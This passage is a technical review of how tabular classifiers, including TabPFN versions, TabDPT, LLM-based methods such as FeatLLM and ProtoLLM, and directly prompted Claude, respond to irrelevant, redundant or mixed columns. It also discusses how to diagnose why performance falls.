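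A third experiment connects these results to rotation invariance, which makes it hard for an algorithm to single out useless columns. Randomly rotating the tables reversed the usual ranking, so that the neural networks beat the tree ensembles and the ResNet beat the FT-Transformer. The ResNet's accuracy didn't change, while the other models lost accuracy. Removing the least important half of the columns before rotating reduced these losses, as one would expect if the original columns help partly by letting a model drop the useless ones individually.

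The curves show the direction of the effect better than its size. They plot rescaled accuracy averaged over tables, so a gap on the graph doesn't translate directly into percentage points. The bands show the best and worst of 30 reorderings of the tuning search, so they reflect luck in tuning but leave out variation from the random draw of noise columns. The training sets were also large. With 10,000 rows, a typical chance correlation is only about 0.01, so these results don't show what happens to a classifier trained on eight patients.

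### The first TabPFN and two possible remedies

Hollmann and colleagues repeated both tests on smaller tables, with at most 1,000 training rows, and added shuffled copies of the original columns instead of Gaussian noise. They used two-class tables with no more than 50 columns, because adding the copies doubled each table's width and this version of TabPFN couldn't handle more than 100 columns. LightGBM's score stayed roughly constant as the number of columns doubled, while the scores of TabPFN and an MLP fell.

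The comparison is loose because LightGBM and the MLP ran without tuning. The paper says it aims only to describe how the three kinds of model behave, not to rank them.

The removal test gave a clearer result here than in the earlier study. The MLP's score rose when the researchers dropped the 20% of columns that a random forest ranked lowest. Removing columns can't add information, so a rise is better evidence that those columns had hurt the MLP than a narrowing gap is. The scores of TabPFN and LightGBM changed little until about 30% of the columns were gone, then declined steadily.

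Hollmann and colleagues attribute this weakness to the synthetic tables on which they pretrained TabPFN. They had not designed these tables to contain many uninformative columns, so the model had little chance to learn to ignore them. They propose including more such columns in pretraining. The architecture may also have contributed. TabPFN lost only a little accuracy when they rotated the tables, which suggests that, much like the MLP, it made little use of the columns' original orientation.

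Another remedy is to select columns before training. Every selection method that Cherepanova and colleagues compared let through fewer random columns than noisy copies or products, so selection should help most against random columns, the kind that sweeps use most often. A hospital that tests its whole pipeline, including selection, with Gaussian noise may therefore get a flatter curve than with the partly useful columns that accumulate in practice.

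### TabPFN v2 with up to 510 random columns

Version 2 of TabPFN came with new pretraining data, which its designers intended to cover uninformative columns as well as missing values and outliers. In April 2026, Hu and Ghelichi tested it on synthetic two-class tables with 1,500 labelled rows and two informative columns. They added random columns until the total width had risen from 4 to 512, and the AUC stayed high throughout. They also repeated the sweep on three variants of the task:

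| Variant | AUC, 8 columns | AUC, 64 columns | AUC, 512 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Two clusters of rows per class instead of one | 0.986 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Classes closer together | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.875 |

Scores on the first two variants are close to 1, so a loss would be hard to see. The third is more informative, and its AUC is 1.3 points lower with 512 columns than with 8. If each width had its own test set of 1,500 rows, that difference would be about one standard error. The result is therefore compatible with no loss or with a loss of two or three points.

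Hu and Ghelichi ran no other classifier, so their experiment can't show whether TabPFN tolerates noise better than a tree ensemble would. The task also appears easy. In the main experiment, the AUC with eight columns was 0.974, so if the two useful columns vary independently within each class, at least one must have a correlation of about 0.7 with the label. In 1,500 rows, the highest correlation among 510 random columns would typically be about 0.08. A decision tree could easily pick the useful column for its first split, as could a program that ranked the columns by correlation.

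A classifier that gives every column a weight would have more trouble with this task. One example is linear discriminant analysis, which uses the weighted sum of columns that best separates two classes. By a standard approximation, its AUC on an idealised version of the main task would fall from 0.97 with 8 columns to about 0.93 with 512. In the variant with closer classes, it would fall from 0.89 to about 0.79. TabPFN's 0.875 is much better than 0.79. The experiment is therefore good evidence that TabPFN v2 avoids the losses of a simple linear method, but many methods that pick out individual columns could probably do the same.

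The result also depends on having plenty of rows. With eight labelled rows, the best of 510 random columns would typically have a correlation of about 0.92 with the label, well above the useful column's 0.7. No classifier could then identify the useful column from the data alone.

Noisy labels could also make wide tables harder to learn from, since in the theory of Warmuth and colleagues they put rotation-invariant algorithms at a disadvantage. Hu and Ghelichi flipped up to 35% of the training labels and again found a stable AUC, but those tables had 6,000 rows and only 16 columns. The widest tables had only 1% of their labels assigned at random.

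### What attention and SHAP values add

Hu and Ghelichi also examined how much attention the model gave each column. In a table with two useful and six random columns, an early layer attended mainly to the label, the middle layers spread their attention over the columns, and the last of the 12 layers concentrated on the two useful ones. SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the individual columns, also attributed most of the prediction to the two useful columns and almost nothing to the random ones.

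In wide tables, the random columns together can get most of the attention even when each useful column gets far more than the average random one. The paper reports the average attention on a useful column divided by the average on any other column. At 512 columns, this ratio was between 126 and 168 in the three variants. Only two of those columns are useful and the other 510 are random, so with a ratio of 168 the useful pair gets 2 × 168 = 336 units of attention for every 510 that go to the random columns, or about 40% of the total. With a ratio of 126, the share is 33%. With eight columns, the same calculation gives about 95%.

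In the widest tables, the random columns together therefore received most of the attention paid to columns, yet the AUC hardly changed. Perhaps the attention was spread so thinly that the columns' effects averaged out, or later steps discarded them. Attention shows where a model takes information from but not how much that information changes the prediction, so we can't tell from these figures whether either explanation is right.

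Redundant columns had a different effect on attention. In tables fixed at 512 columns, Hu and Ghelichi replaced up to 128 of the random columns with squares, products, sines and exponentials of the two useful ones, each rescaled and shifted by random amounts. The AUC again barely changed, and in the variant with a different seed it was 0.997 at every step. But the attention ratio fell from 81 with two redundant columns to 6 with 128, as attention shifted from the original columns to the derived ones.

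The SHAP values also shifted. With eight derived columns, one of the two original columns no longer ranked in the top two, so anyone using SHAP to explain the model would have named a derived column as a main driver of the prediction. The prediction wouldn't have been any worse, but an explanation that changes when someone adds a redundant column is a poor basis for deciding which measurements a hospital should keep collecting.

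The attention findings may not carry over to other versions of TabPFN. Hu and Ghelichi chose a version 2 model that processes each column separately, while TabPFN v2.5 groups columns in threes. They also turned off the usual averaging over several predictions. Both choices made the attention easier to read, but averaging might have reduced the effect of noise.

### Foundation models that differ

Some tabular foundation models are more robust than others. In *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant columns to regression tables, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. They added shuffled copies of columns to 42 real tables, and independent noise to synthetic tables in which exactly five columns matter. They added up to seven times the original number of columns.

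The score was R², the share of the outcome's variation that the predictions account for. The models performed about equally well on the original tables. This table gives the median drop in R² when seven out of every eight columns were irrelevant:

| Model | Synthetic tables | Real tables |
|---|---|---|
| TabDPT v1.2 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |

TabDPT lost more than TabPFN v2 on 95% of the real tables, so a few unusual datasets can't explain the difference. TabPFN v3 and another foundation model, TabICL v2, also stayed close to their original scores. TabDPT became less sensitive with each release from v1.0 to v1.3, but every release was still much more sensitive than TabPFN v2.

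Zhao and colleagues switched off TabDPT's search, which can normally find the labelled rows most similar to the test row so that the model uses only those. Irrelevant columns blur the distances between rows, so in everyday use they could also distort this search, and the measured loss may not match what a user would see.

To check directly whether predictions depended on the added columns, they also shuffled only one irrelevant column in the test rows and measured how far the predictions moved. On real tables with the most added columns, the median movement for TabDPT was more than 8.5 times that for TabPFN v2, and TabDPT moved more on all 42 tables. This check is easy to add to any sweep, needs no labels for the test rows, and can reveal reliance on an irrelevant column even when the score does not change.

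### Why the newer models may be more robust

Like the first TabPFN, TabDPT turns each row into a single token before the transformer processes it. TabPFN v2 makes a separate token for each cell. It then alternates between comparing cells in the same column and cells in the same row, which keeps the columns distinct inside the model. TabDPT and TabPFN v2 also differ in their pretraining data, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

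Zhao and colleagues separated the two by training small models of both designs on identical synthetic tasks. In each task the outcome was a weighted sum of 10 or 20 uncorrelated columns plus noise. Either one column mattered, or half of them, or all of them. For these tasks the best possible prediction has an exact formula, in which the weight of column j is

weight = λ · qⱼ · cⱼ

Here cⱼ is the average product of column j and the outcome over the labelled rows, which measures how strongly the two are related. The factor λ shrinks every weight slightly to allow for noise, and qⱼ is the probability that column j matters at all, given the labelled rows.

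Suppose a dataset has 100 labelled rows and 10 columns, only one of which matters, with the noise level used in the experiment. The useful column has c = 0.5, and each of the other nine has c = 0.15, a typical chance value. The formula gives q = 0.94 for the useful column and 0.007 for each of the others, so their weights are about 0.46 and 0.001. If all 10 columns were known to matter, q would be 1 for every column and the weights would be 0.41 and 0.12. The difference is almost entirely due to q, which brings the weights of columns that probably don't matter close to zero. To calculate q, a model has to compare each column with all the others, which is easier if each column has its own token.

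The results fit this explanation. Zhao and colleagues measured each model's error as the squared distance between its predictions and the best possible ones, divided by the size of the best possible ones. When only one column mattered, the row-based model's error was higher than the cell-based model's by 0.34 with 10 columns and by 0.63 with 20. Nearly all of this gap came from wrong weights on the columns. When every column mattered, the two models' errors were practically the same.

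The remedy that Hollmann and colleagues proposed, adding irrelevant columns to the pretraining data, may not have been enough to fix the first TabPFN without a change in architecture. The row-based model trained only on tasks with one useful column, and it still did much worse than the cell-based model. However, the experiment used small models and simple linear tasks, and the paper doesn't claim that a deep row-based model can't do the calculation. TabDPT's improvement between releases also suggests that such models can get better.

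### Accuracy and stability side by side

The studies so far mostly report average performance. Lee and colleagues also measured how much predictions differ between draws of random columns. They added Gaussian columns to 16 real classification tables, up to 20% of the original column count, and averaged over three runs. One of the classifiers was their own, Table2Image, which converts each row into a small image-like grid and classifies it with a compact neural network. Another was an MLP with the same number of parameters.

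In the table below, each change in accuracy is the average at 20% minus the average on the original tables. Instability is scored from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and averaged over the widths tested.

| Classifier | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, 20% added | Change (points) | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table2Image | 0.876 | 0.854 | −2.2 | 0.114 |
| MLP | 0.868 | 0.851 | −1.7 | 0.127 |
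| TabTransformer | 0.837 | 0.840 | +0.3 | 0.138 |
| XGBoost | 0.843 | 0.837 | −0.6 | 0.081 |
| Support vector machine | 0.833 | 0.824 | −0.9 | 0.081 |

Table2Image was the most accurate classifier at every stage shown, but it also lost the most accuracy. It still led at 20% because it started higher, not because it was more robust. The paper emphasizes absolute scores, which makes this easy to overlook, though it acknowledges that Table2Image doesn't consistently degrade more slowly than the MLP. Table2Image and the MLP both lost 1.2 points of AUC.

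The TabTransformer results show why the last two columns should be read together. The researchers included this transformer-based network because of its reported robustness to noisy columns. It lost no accuracy on average, but its predictions varied more between draws than those of any other classifier. Judged on accuracy alone, it would look like the most robust of the five.

XGBoost lost less accuracy than the MLP and gave steadier predictions, matching the 2022 pattern. The differences are small, though, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. The TabTransformer's gain of 0.3 points is probably mostly noise, since irrelevant columns carry no useful information, so other differences of that size may be noise too. Few columns were added, especially to narrow tables.

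Some of the neural networks' instability may not be specific to irrelevant columns. Small changes in the input can alter how a network trains, much as a new random seed would. Table2Image also uses new random numbers for each prediction. Lee and colleagues don't report a noise floor to show how much instability existed without the added columns.

The degradation thresholds seem to contradict the averages. For a 3-point loss of AUC, the threshold is 18.9 for XGBoost and 10.0 for the support vector machine, compared with 69.1 for the MLP, which would make the first two the most fragile classifiers. But under the paper's definition, no threshold can be below 25. The published figures must have been calculated differently, so they are not a good reason to prefer the MLP.

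### The studies compared

| Study | Columns added | Amount | Models | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2022 | Gaussian noise | Increasing numbers | ResNet, FT-Transformer, tree ensembles | The ResNet fell further behind the others |
| Hollmann and colleagues, 2022 | Shuffled copies | Up to 100% of the original number | First TabPFN, MLP, LightGBM | TabPFN and the MLP lost performance; LightGBM stayed roughly constant |
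| Cherepanova and colleagues, 2023 | Random columns, noisy copies, products | Varying shares of the table | Column-selection methods | Random columns were the easiest to screen out |
| Hu and Ghelichi, 2026 | Random columns | 2 to 510, beside two useful ones | TabPFN v2 | Stable AUC on synthetic tasks; no other classifier tested |
| Hu and Ghelichi, 2026 | Nonlinear functions of useful columns | 1 to 128 of 512 columns | TabPFN v2 | Stable AUC, but attention and SHAP values shifted to the new columns |
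| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | Gaussian noise | 5% to 20% of the original number | Table2Image, MLP, TabTransformer, XGBoost, support vector machine | Accuracy changed by −2.2 to +0.3 points; XGBoost and the support vector machine were the most stable |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Shuffled copies or independent noise | Up to seven times the original number | TabDPT, TabPFN v2 and v3, TabICL v2 | In regression, only TabDPT lost much |

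## Results for classifiers built on language models

The borrowed-column sweep comes from the 2024 paper that introduced FeatLLM, in which a language model writes rules and a small linear model weights them. FeatLLM was more robust than its rivals to off-topic columns, but became unstable when the borrowed names sounded medical. In later experiments that removed column names and widened tables without adding noise, a far stronger language model dropped to the level of guessing.

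### How FeatLLM chooses its columns

Han and colleagues built FeatLLM on GPT-3.5 with a two-step prompt. First, the model uses only general knowledge to write a short sentence on how each column relates to heart disease. Then it uses those sentences and the labelled patients to write its conditions. In the paper's example, the conditions for disease include an age between 50 and 70 and chest pain during exercise.

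For each diagnosis, the linear model adds up the weights of the rules that a patient satisfies, and the difference between the two scores determines the probability. Suppose every rule has a weight of 0.5 and a patient satisfies seven rules for disease and three against. The scores are 3.5 and 1.5, which gives an 88% probability of disease. If the patient also satisfies a rule for disease based on a random column, the probability rises to 92%. One bad rule does little damage unless the linear model gives it a large weight. Weights can't be negative, so the model can ignore a bad rule but can't count it as evidence for the other diagnosis.

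The first step could protect against inserted columns because it has the model judge each column by its name before looking for patterns in the rows. The separation isn't strict, though, because the labelled patients are already in the prompt when the model writes its first sentence.

### Census columns on heart patients

Han and colleagues used eight labelled patients and added columns from the Adult census table one after another. FeatLLM's AUC fell least, and only 1–2% of its rules used an added column. A full FeatLLM classifier for two classes has 400 rules (20 repeats with 20 rules each), so 1–2% is four to eight rules. If the model had spread its rules evenly across all columns, five added columns alongside the 11 original ones would have received 31% of the rules.

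Han and colleagues think the reasoning about column names is the likely cause. Averaging may also have helped. If rules that use inserted columns occur independently across the 20 repeats, at least two thirds of the repeats contain none, and these dilute the errors of the rest. On the original tables, removing the averaging lowered mean AUC across 13 datasets by 7.0 points at eight shots, and removing the first reasoning step lowered it by 3.6. Running the sweep with each part removed in turn would show which one protects against inserted columns.

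The paper publishes the curves as a graph with no list of values, so the order of the classifiers is clearer than the size of the gaps. It does list the scores on the original heart table at eight shots:

| Classifier | Role of the language model | AUC × 100 (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | GPT-3.5 predicts each patient's label | 65.5 (3.8) |
| TABLET | The same, with hints from a separate classifier | 69.9 (10.8) |
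| TabLLM | T0, an older open model, after fine-tuning | 70.1 (7.9) |
| TabPFN | None | 77.9 (2.3) |
| Logistic regression | None | 78.1 (10.6) |
| FeatLLM | GPT-3.5 writes the rules | 79.5 (2.2) |

FeatLLM's smaller drop isn't a floor effect, because FeatLLM started 29 points above chance and in-context learning only 15, so FeatLLM had further to fall. Han and colleagues left XGBoost out of the graph because it started so low, at 55.9. They also left out STUNT because it learns from unlabelled patients as well, though it had the highest score on this table (88.8).

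The comparison between FeatLLM and in-context learning is the most informative, because both methods use GPT-3.5 and both see the column names. In-context learning still lost more, so column names in the prompt aren't enough to protect a classifier. But FeatLLM also averages more, combining 20 sets of rules, while the in-context scores average three answers per patient.

Adult may also be an unusually easy donor to recognise. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, found that GPT-3.5 could continue the opening rows of Adult word for word. A model that has memorised part of a table might treat its columns as foreign to a heart table, regardless of their apparent relevance. Columns from a lesser-known donor would make a harder test.

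### Relevant names over random values

When Han and colleagues inserted columns from Myocardial, the table of heart-attack patients, FeatLLM's performance became unstable and the other language-model methods lost a lot of AUC. The share of rules that used inserted columns rose to 7–8%, or about 30 of the 400. At that rate, only about a fifth of the repeats would have no such rules, so averaging over repeats protects much less against them.

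The names cause this because the model uses them to choose which columns to write rules about. A column about chronic heart failure looks relevant, and eight labelled rows are seldom enough to show that its values are random. A rule that is true or false at random agrees with at least six of eight labels 14% of the time, and the linear model may then give it a large weight. The share of rules that use the inserted columns can therefore understate their effect on the predictions.

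With 64 labelled patients, a random rule reaches the same 75% agreement only about once in 26,000 tries. Han and colleagues expect the instability to shrink with more labelled rows, because the linear model can learn to discount these rules. Their results on the original tables fit that expectation. Learning the weights, instead of counting every rule equally, raised AUC by 2.7 points at eight shots and 4.9 at 64. The gain from the first reasoning step fell from 3.6 points to 1.7 over the same range.

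Another experiment shows that a language model's general knowledge can outweigh the data. Han and colleagues reversed the labels of the training rows in Adult, then scored the rules without learned weights or averaging. Rules that fit the reversed labels would have had an AUC far below 50. At eight shots the average was 71, compared with 83 under the true labels, so most of the rules still reflected the model's general knowledge about income. The standard deviation rose from 7 to 19 because the rules fit the reversed labels in only some runs. The average then fell with each doubling of the labelled rows, to 56 at 64 shots.

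That experiment reproduces the Myocardial problem without inserting anything. When column names and data conflict, the model may follow either in a given run, so the results look unstable. Some of the instability with Myocardial could also come from coding errors. GPT-3.5 writes the code that applies the rules, and it makes more mistakes with categorical columns, which make up most of Myocardial. On the original tables, the code failed 13% of the time for Myocardial and under 3% for Heart.

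### ProtoLLM's sweep

*LLM Empowered Prototype Learning for Zero and Few-Shot Tasks on Tabular Data* repeats the test with its own method, ProtoLLM, which uses GPT-3.5 to supply typical values instead of rules. For each column, ProtoLLM prompts GPT-3.5 ten times for the values to expect in each class, without showing it any data. It averages each class's answers with the labelled rows of that class to get a prototype, a typical member of the class. To classify a new row, it multiplies each column by an importance weight, also from GPT-3.5, and picks the class with the nearest prototype.

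The sweep added as many as five columns from Adult to Bank, the term-deposit table, with four labelled customers. Performance stayed stable, which the paper attributes to the weights. The weights can have a large effect because a column's contribution to the squared distance is proportional to the square of its weight. In the table of cars, GPT-3.5 gave "safety" a weight of 0.6 and "doors" a weight of 0.1, so the same gap between a car and a prototype adds 36 times as much to the squared distance for "safety" as for "doors".

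But the curve might have been flat without the weights. Four shots means two labelled customers per class, and the prototype averages their values with ten from GPT-3.5, so any chance difference between the classes in an inserted column shrinks to a sixth of its size. The labelled customers also made little difference to begin with. ProtoLLM's AUC on Bank was 82.9 without them and 82.5 with four, so chance matches between an inserted column and their labels could not do much harm.

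A column's name could still mislead ProtoLLM. If GPT-3.5 associates depositors with more education, the two prototypes will differ on a borrowed "education" column, and its random values will push customers towards one class or the other. Adult contains columns of this kind, so the flat curve is some evidence that they don't mislead ProtoLLM. The evidence would be stronger if the borrowed columns came from another table about bank customers.

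Running the sweep again with equal weights would directly test the paper's explanation. On nine original tables at four shots, the weights raised the average AUC from 75.2 to 77.0, a modest gain. Getting the weights requires a single prompt that describes all the columns, and ProtoLLM skipped this step for Myocardial, which has 111 columns. The method therefore loses this protection on very wide tables, where it would matter most.

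The two papers together cover three pairs of tables, and in both the researchers tested their own method with GPT-3.5. In an outside comparison on 32 real datasets, Grushina and colleagues found that direct prompting matched or beat FeatLLM at every number of shots. Those tables had no inserted columns, so the result doesn't contradict the sweep. It does mean that FeatLLM's robustness, if it carries over to newer models, would have to justify the method's added complexity.

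### Wider tables without noise

There is evidence from as early as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that language models struggle with the sheer number of columns. Bordt and colleagues removed the column names from tables and standardised the values, so that the models had only the numbers to learn from. Both models did better than chance but fell behind conventional algorithms as the number of columns grew. GPT-4 improved with more labelled rows, while GPT-3.5's performance changed less. Bordt and colleagues concluded that much of the models' success on unfamiliar tables came from general knowledge about the subject.

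In August 2026, Garnelo and Czarnecki reported a similar weakness in Claude Opus 4.6, using the random mixtures described earlier. They replaced the columns of 11 tables with weighted sums of those columns, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or more sums, up to the original number of columns. (The abstract's 31 datasets are these 11 plus 20 artificial tasks with two columns.) The column headings were plain integers. Claude received 120 to 552 labelled rows, far more than in the FeatLLM sweep, and predicted the test rows without tools.

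Claude's rescaled accuracy (0 for guessing, 1 for the best conventional classifier) fell by 0.009 per column. For the eight conventional classifiers, the change per column was between 0.000 and +0.012. By about 16 columns, Claude did no better than guessing the most common class on most of the tables. Its accuracy fell even though the wide versions of the tables kept information that the narrow ones had lost.

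The correlation between width and Claude's score was only −0.21, so width accounts for about 4% of the variation, partly because the calculation pools easy and hard tables. The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as one observation. If the sweep's 1,500 scored predictions were independent, a correlation of −0.21 would be far beyond chance. But they come from 60 combinations of table and width, and the same correlation among 60 averages would have a p-value of about 0.11. Widths above 22 columns also come from only five of the tables. The trend within each table is better evidence. It was downward in all 11, which would have a chance of about 1 in 2,000 if width had no effect.

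The artificial tasks provide stronger evidence. Each starts with points on a plane, arranged in patterns such as circles, stripes or spirals. Garnelo and Czarnecki expanded the two coordinates into as many as 64 columns, each a mixture of the two. As they added columns for the same points, Claude's score dropped rapidly, while every conventional classifier's score stayed level or improved.

All 64 of those columns are relevant, and almost any two of them are enough to recover the original point. Claude could have ignored the other 62 and faced a task much like the two-column one. So it failed both to combine the columns and to ignore the ones it didn't need.

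The mixing weights could distort the distances between points, but probably not enough to explain the drop. With many mixtures and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, those distances keep nearly the same proportions. With weights between 0 and 1, the pattern stretches about 2.6 times as much along one diagonal as along the other, which makes nearby points harder to tell apart in one direction. The same distortion affects a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose performance didn't decline.

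Scale is a more serious concern for the 11 benchmark tables, because Claude received the mixtures unscaled. When one original column dominates every mixture, the information from the other columns appears only as small differences between large numbers. Software handles such differences easily, but a language model working in text may not. The artificial tasks are less affected by this problem and show the same decline, so scale can't be the whole explanation.

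Noisy or overlapping classes don't seem to be the explanation either. In another experiment, Garnelo and Czarnecki moved one class away from the other in five steps until the two no longer overlapped along the line between their centres. The conventional classifiers then succeeded, but Claude reached a rescaled accuracy of only about 0.4. Moving a class along that line spreads the shift over many columns, so the classes may still overlap in each one. Claude's low accuracy may therefore reflect the same difficulty with combining columns. In the reading test, Claude had no trouble when a single column contained the answer.

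Grushina and colleagues also found that performance fell as dimension rose, but their evidence is weaker. They generated synthetic tables of increasing complexity and gave the models no labelled rows. As the data's estimated underlying dimension rose from 4.8 to 32, the AUC of GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.61 to 0.53. However, the tasks also became harder in other ways, and the performance of TabPFN-3 Plus, given 16 labelled rows, declined across the tables in the same order. They also reversed any AUC below 0.5, which may have contributed to the drop. An arbitrary ranking tends to have an AUC further from 0.5 when a few dimensions determine the label, so the reversal would make blind guesses look better on the simpler tables.

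### Which classifier does it resemble?

Garnelo and Czarnecki then looked for a conventional classifier that makes the same predictions as Claude. On the two-column tasks, Claude received 60 labelled points and classified a grid of 400 others. A Gaussian process, which gives closer labelled points more influence on each prediction, matched Claude's predictions on 91.6% of the grid. Copying the label of the nearest labelled point matched 91.0%. Qwen3-235B, an open model, also behaved most like methods based on distance.

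On the 11 benchmark tables, none of 252 configurations of conventional classifiers matched more than 64.8% of Claude's predictions. The 30 closest matched between 64.0% and 64.8%, and they included methods as different as shallow random forests and Gaussian processes. If Claude had kept predicting from nearby points, one of the distance-based configurations should have matched its predictions clearly more often than the others.

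The drop from 91.6% to 64.8% exaggerates the change because the two figures measure agreement with different kinds of answers. On the grids, Garnelo and Czarnecki compared each classifier with Claude's majority vote over ten runs, which removes much of the randomness in its answers. On the benchmark tables, they used single answers at a temperature of 1.0. If Claude gave its preferred answer to each row only 65% of the time, even a classifier that predicted every preferred answer would agree with a single run on only 65% of rows. Three of the tables also have six or more classes, which leaves more room for disagreement. Asking Claude the same questions twice would show how much agreement is possible.

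They also tested whether Claude might be behaving like an ordinary classifier, but predicting the most common class more often as tables gain columns. They randomly replaced some of each conventional classifier's predictions with the most common class, choosing the rate that matched Claude as closely as possible. This raised agreement with Claude by at most 0.64 percentage points, which they take as evidence against the idea.

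This test could easily miss the effect it is meant to detect. Suppose Claude copies a nearest-neighbour classifier 70% of the time and otherwise picks the most common class. On rows where the nearest neighbour has a rarer class, the unaltered classifier agrees with Claude 70% of the time. If the classifier also switches to the most common class at random for 30% of rows, they agree only 58% of the time, because the two rarely switch on the same rows. The best tuning would then add no noise, even though the random-error explanation is correct. Claude may therefore still behave like an ordinary classifier with growing random errors.

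If Claude says it ignored an inserted column, that is only weak evidence that it did. When Garnelo and Czarnecki asked it to make predictions and state its rule on the 20 two-column tasks, both the predictions and the rule matched the true pattern in six. In four more, the predictions were largely right but the rule was wrong, and in the other ten neither was right. Those ten failures also show that Claude can fail even with only two columns, at least when it has to state its rule in the same answer.

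### How far the width result extends

The sweep mainly tested Claude, since Qwen was used only in the two-column comparison. Claude had to answer in a single response, with no code, although with tools it could have fitted a logistic regression to the same file. The result is evidence against pasting a wide table into a prompt and asking for predictions, but it is weak evidence about an assistant that can run an analysis.

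Failed calls can't explain the decline, as the 1,500 queries needed only 1,531 attempts. The study has a commercial connection to its subject. Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, and she and Czarnecki wrote the white paper for Nexus, a tabular foundation model. The study's conclusion recommends purpose-built tabular models and cites the white paper, but the sweep includes no such model. The sweep shows that Claude did worse than conventional classifiers, most of them decades old. The study describes the data, prompt and settings in enough detail for someone without a commercial connection to repeat the work.

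### Filtering by name and combining by number

The sweeps with borrowed columns and the sweep with mixtures test language models on different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether the models can handle extra columns.

| | FeatLLM and ProtoLLM | Random mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Column names | Real, with descriptions | Integers |
| Added columns | No signal | Signal from the original columns |
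| Labelled rows | 8 or 4 | 120 to 552 |
| Language model | GPT-3.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| What it produces | Rules, or typical values and weights | A prediction for every test row |
| What combines the columns | A simple formula | The language model |

FeatLLM and ProtoLLM use the language model to judge from words whether a column is relevant to the task, and a formula then does the arithmetic. Direct prompting on a table with numbered columns leaves the model to do the arithmetic itself, without descriptive column names. A model could easily be good at judging relevance and bad at arithmetic, so the two sets of results are compatible.

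FeatLLM can show the language model a random subset of the columns in each repeat. This let it run on two naturally wide tables, each with more than 100 columns, on which the direct-prompting methods in the comparison failed. At eight shots, it had an AUC of 76.6 on a table of crime rates, compared with 73.7 for logistic regression. It did not predict well on the other table, Myocardial, where its AUC was 56.2, compared with 55.3 for logistic regression.

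Filtering by name should fail when a random column has a relevant name, as in the Myocardial sweep. It should also fail when the column names mean nothing to the model, as with laboratory codes or anonymised fields, because the model then has no basis for preferring the original columns.

The existing sweeps can't show how much of FeatLLM's advantage comes from the column names and how much from leaving the arithmetic to a formula, because no two sweeps differ in only one of these. Four runs on the same widened heart table would separate the two effects. They would test FeatLLM and direct prompting, each with real and with neutral names, using one language model and the same number of calls. If FeatLLM's advantage disappears under neutral names, it came from filtering columns by name. If it remains, it came from the formula, and the method might also help on tables with uninformative column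 names.

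## What a sweep shows about reliance on spurious correlations

A flat curve shows that a classifier ignores the inserted columns, but not that it ignores spurious columns already in the table, such as a clinic code that predicts heart disease only in the training data. A classifier that is good at finding predictive columns will ignore random numbers and rely on the clinic code.

In experiments by Lee and colleagues, XGBoost lost only 0.6 points of accuracy when they added random columns. It lost up to 38 points, twice as much as the next worst classifier, when they instead added one column that matched the label in training but was random at test time.

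### Columns already in the table

Blanking out original columns in the test rows can show which ones a classifier uses. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) did this on 12 prediction tasks, replacing each numeric column with its training average and each categorical column with its most common value. The drop in performance grew roughly linearly with the strength of the replaced columns' correlation with the label.

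A sweep measures how much the classifier uses each column, but not whether that column's correlation with the label is spurious. Blanking out either age or the clinic code lowers the score, and only someone who knows how the hospital collected the data can say which column would stop being predictive at other hospitals. A sensible routine is to rank the columns by how much the score falls without them, then review the top of the list with that person.

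A classifier can rely on a column and still lose little accuracy when it is replaced, either because another column carries the same information or because the classifier had little accuracy to lose. When Cheng and colleagues replaced every column, all test rows became identical, so a classifier could only give them all the same prediction. On two-class tables, the resulting accuracy gap was 0.375 for XGBoost and 0.080 for TabLLM, the fine-tuned language model. TabLLM's smaller gap isn't evidence of robustness, because it means that TabLLM had barely beaten a constant guess on the intact tables.

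### Why a curve falls

A falling curve shows that the inserted columns hurt performance, but not how. A second experiment can help identify the cause, because each common explanation implies a different result.

| Suspected cause | Comparison | Pattern if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance correlation | More training rows | The loss shrinks as rows increase |
| Input length | Exact duplicates with the same number of tokens | Duplicates cause a similar loss |
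| Prior knowledge | The same random values under suggestive and neutral names | The loss is larger under suggestive names |
| Difficulty in combining columns | Mixtures of the original columns | The score falls although the columns carry signal, while a conventional classifier's score holds |
| Outdated settings | Retuned against frozen settings | Retuning removes most of the loss |

The comparison with more training rows is the least specific, because extra rows also help a decision tree that wastes splits and a rotation-invariant algorithm that has to learn which columns are useless. A better check for chance correlation uses existing runs. For each list of inserted columns, it measures the strongest correlation between any single column and the training labels. If chance correlation is the cause, the lists with the strongest correlations should hurt the classifier most.

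It also helps to shuffle an inserted column in the test rows alone, as Zhao and colleagues did. If no prediction changes, the classifier isn't using that column's values. The column can still have done harm during training, for example if a tree split on it instead of on a useful column.

With a language model, more labelled rows also mean a longer prompt, so the duplicates have to be rerun for each number of rows. The names may also matter less as the number of rows increases, as Han and colleagues expect for FeatLLM.

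Several causes can operate at once. Suppose adding 20 random columns with medical names lowers the AUC of a language model with eight labelled patients by 6 points. The same values under neutral names lower it by 4, and duplicate columns of the same length lower it by 1. The names then account for about 2 points and the length for about 1, which leaves 3. If the loss under neutral names falls to 1 point with 64 patients, and duplicates still lower AUC by 1, those 3 points probably came from chance correlation.

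This subtraction assumes the effects are additive, which they may not be. Both changes are also noisy. If they have independent errors with equal variance, their difference has twice the variance of either, so measuring it as precisely takes twice as many repeats.

### Weaker evidence

A rising curve is poor evidence that a classifier benefits from irrelevant columns, because those columns contain no useful information about the label. The rise is most likely due to noise in the measurements or a leak of the label into the inserted columns. The extra randomness may also help an overfitted model, for instance by making the trees in a forest less alike. A rise is unsurprising with redundant columns or mixtures, which can make the original signal easier to use.

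A classifier that relies on the inserted columns can lose little AUC if its AUC was near the maximum without them. Suppose the columns add enough noise to the classifier's risk scores to double the variance within each class. If the classes start four standard deviations apart, the AUC falls from 0.998 to 0.977, a loss of 0.021. If they start one standard deviation apart, the same noise lowers it from 0.760 to 0.691, a loss of 0.069, which is more than three times as large.

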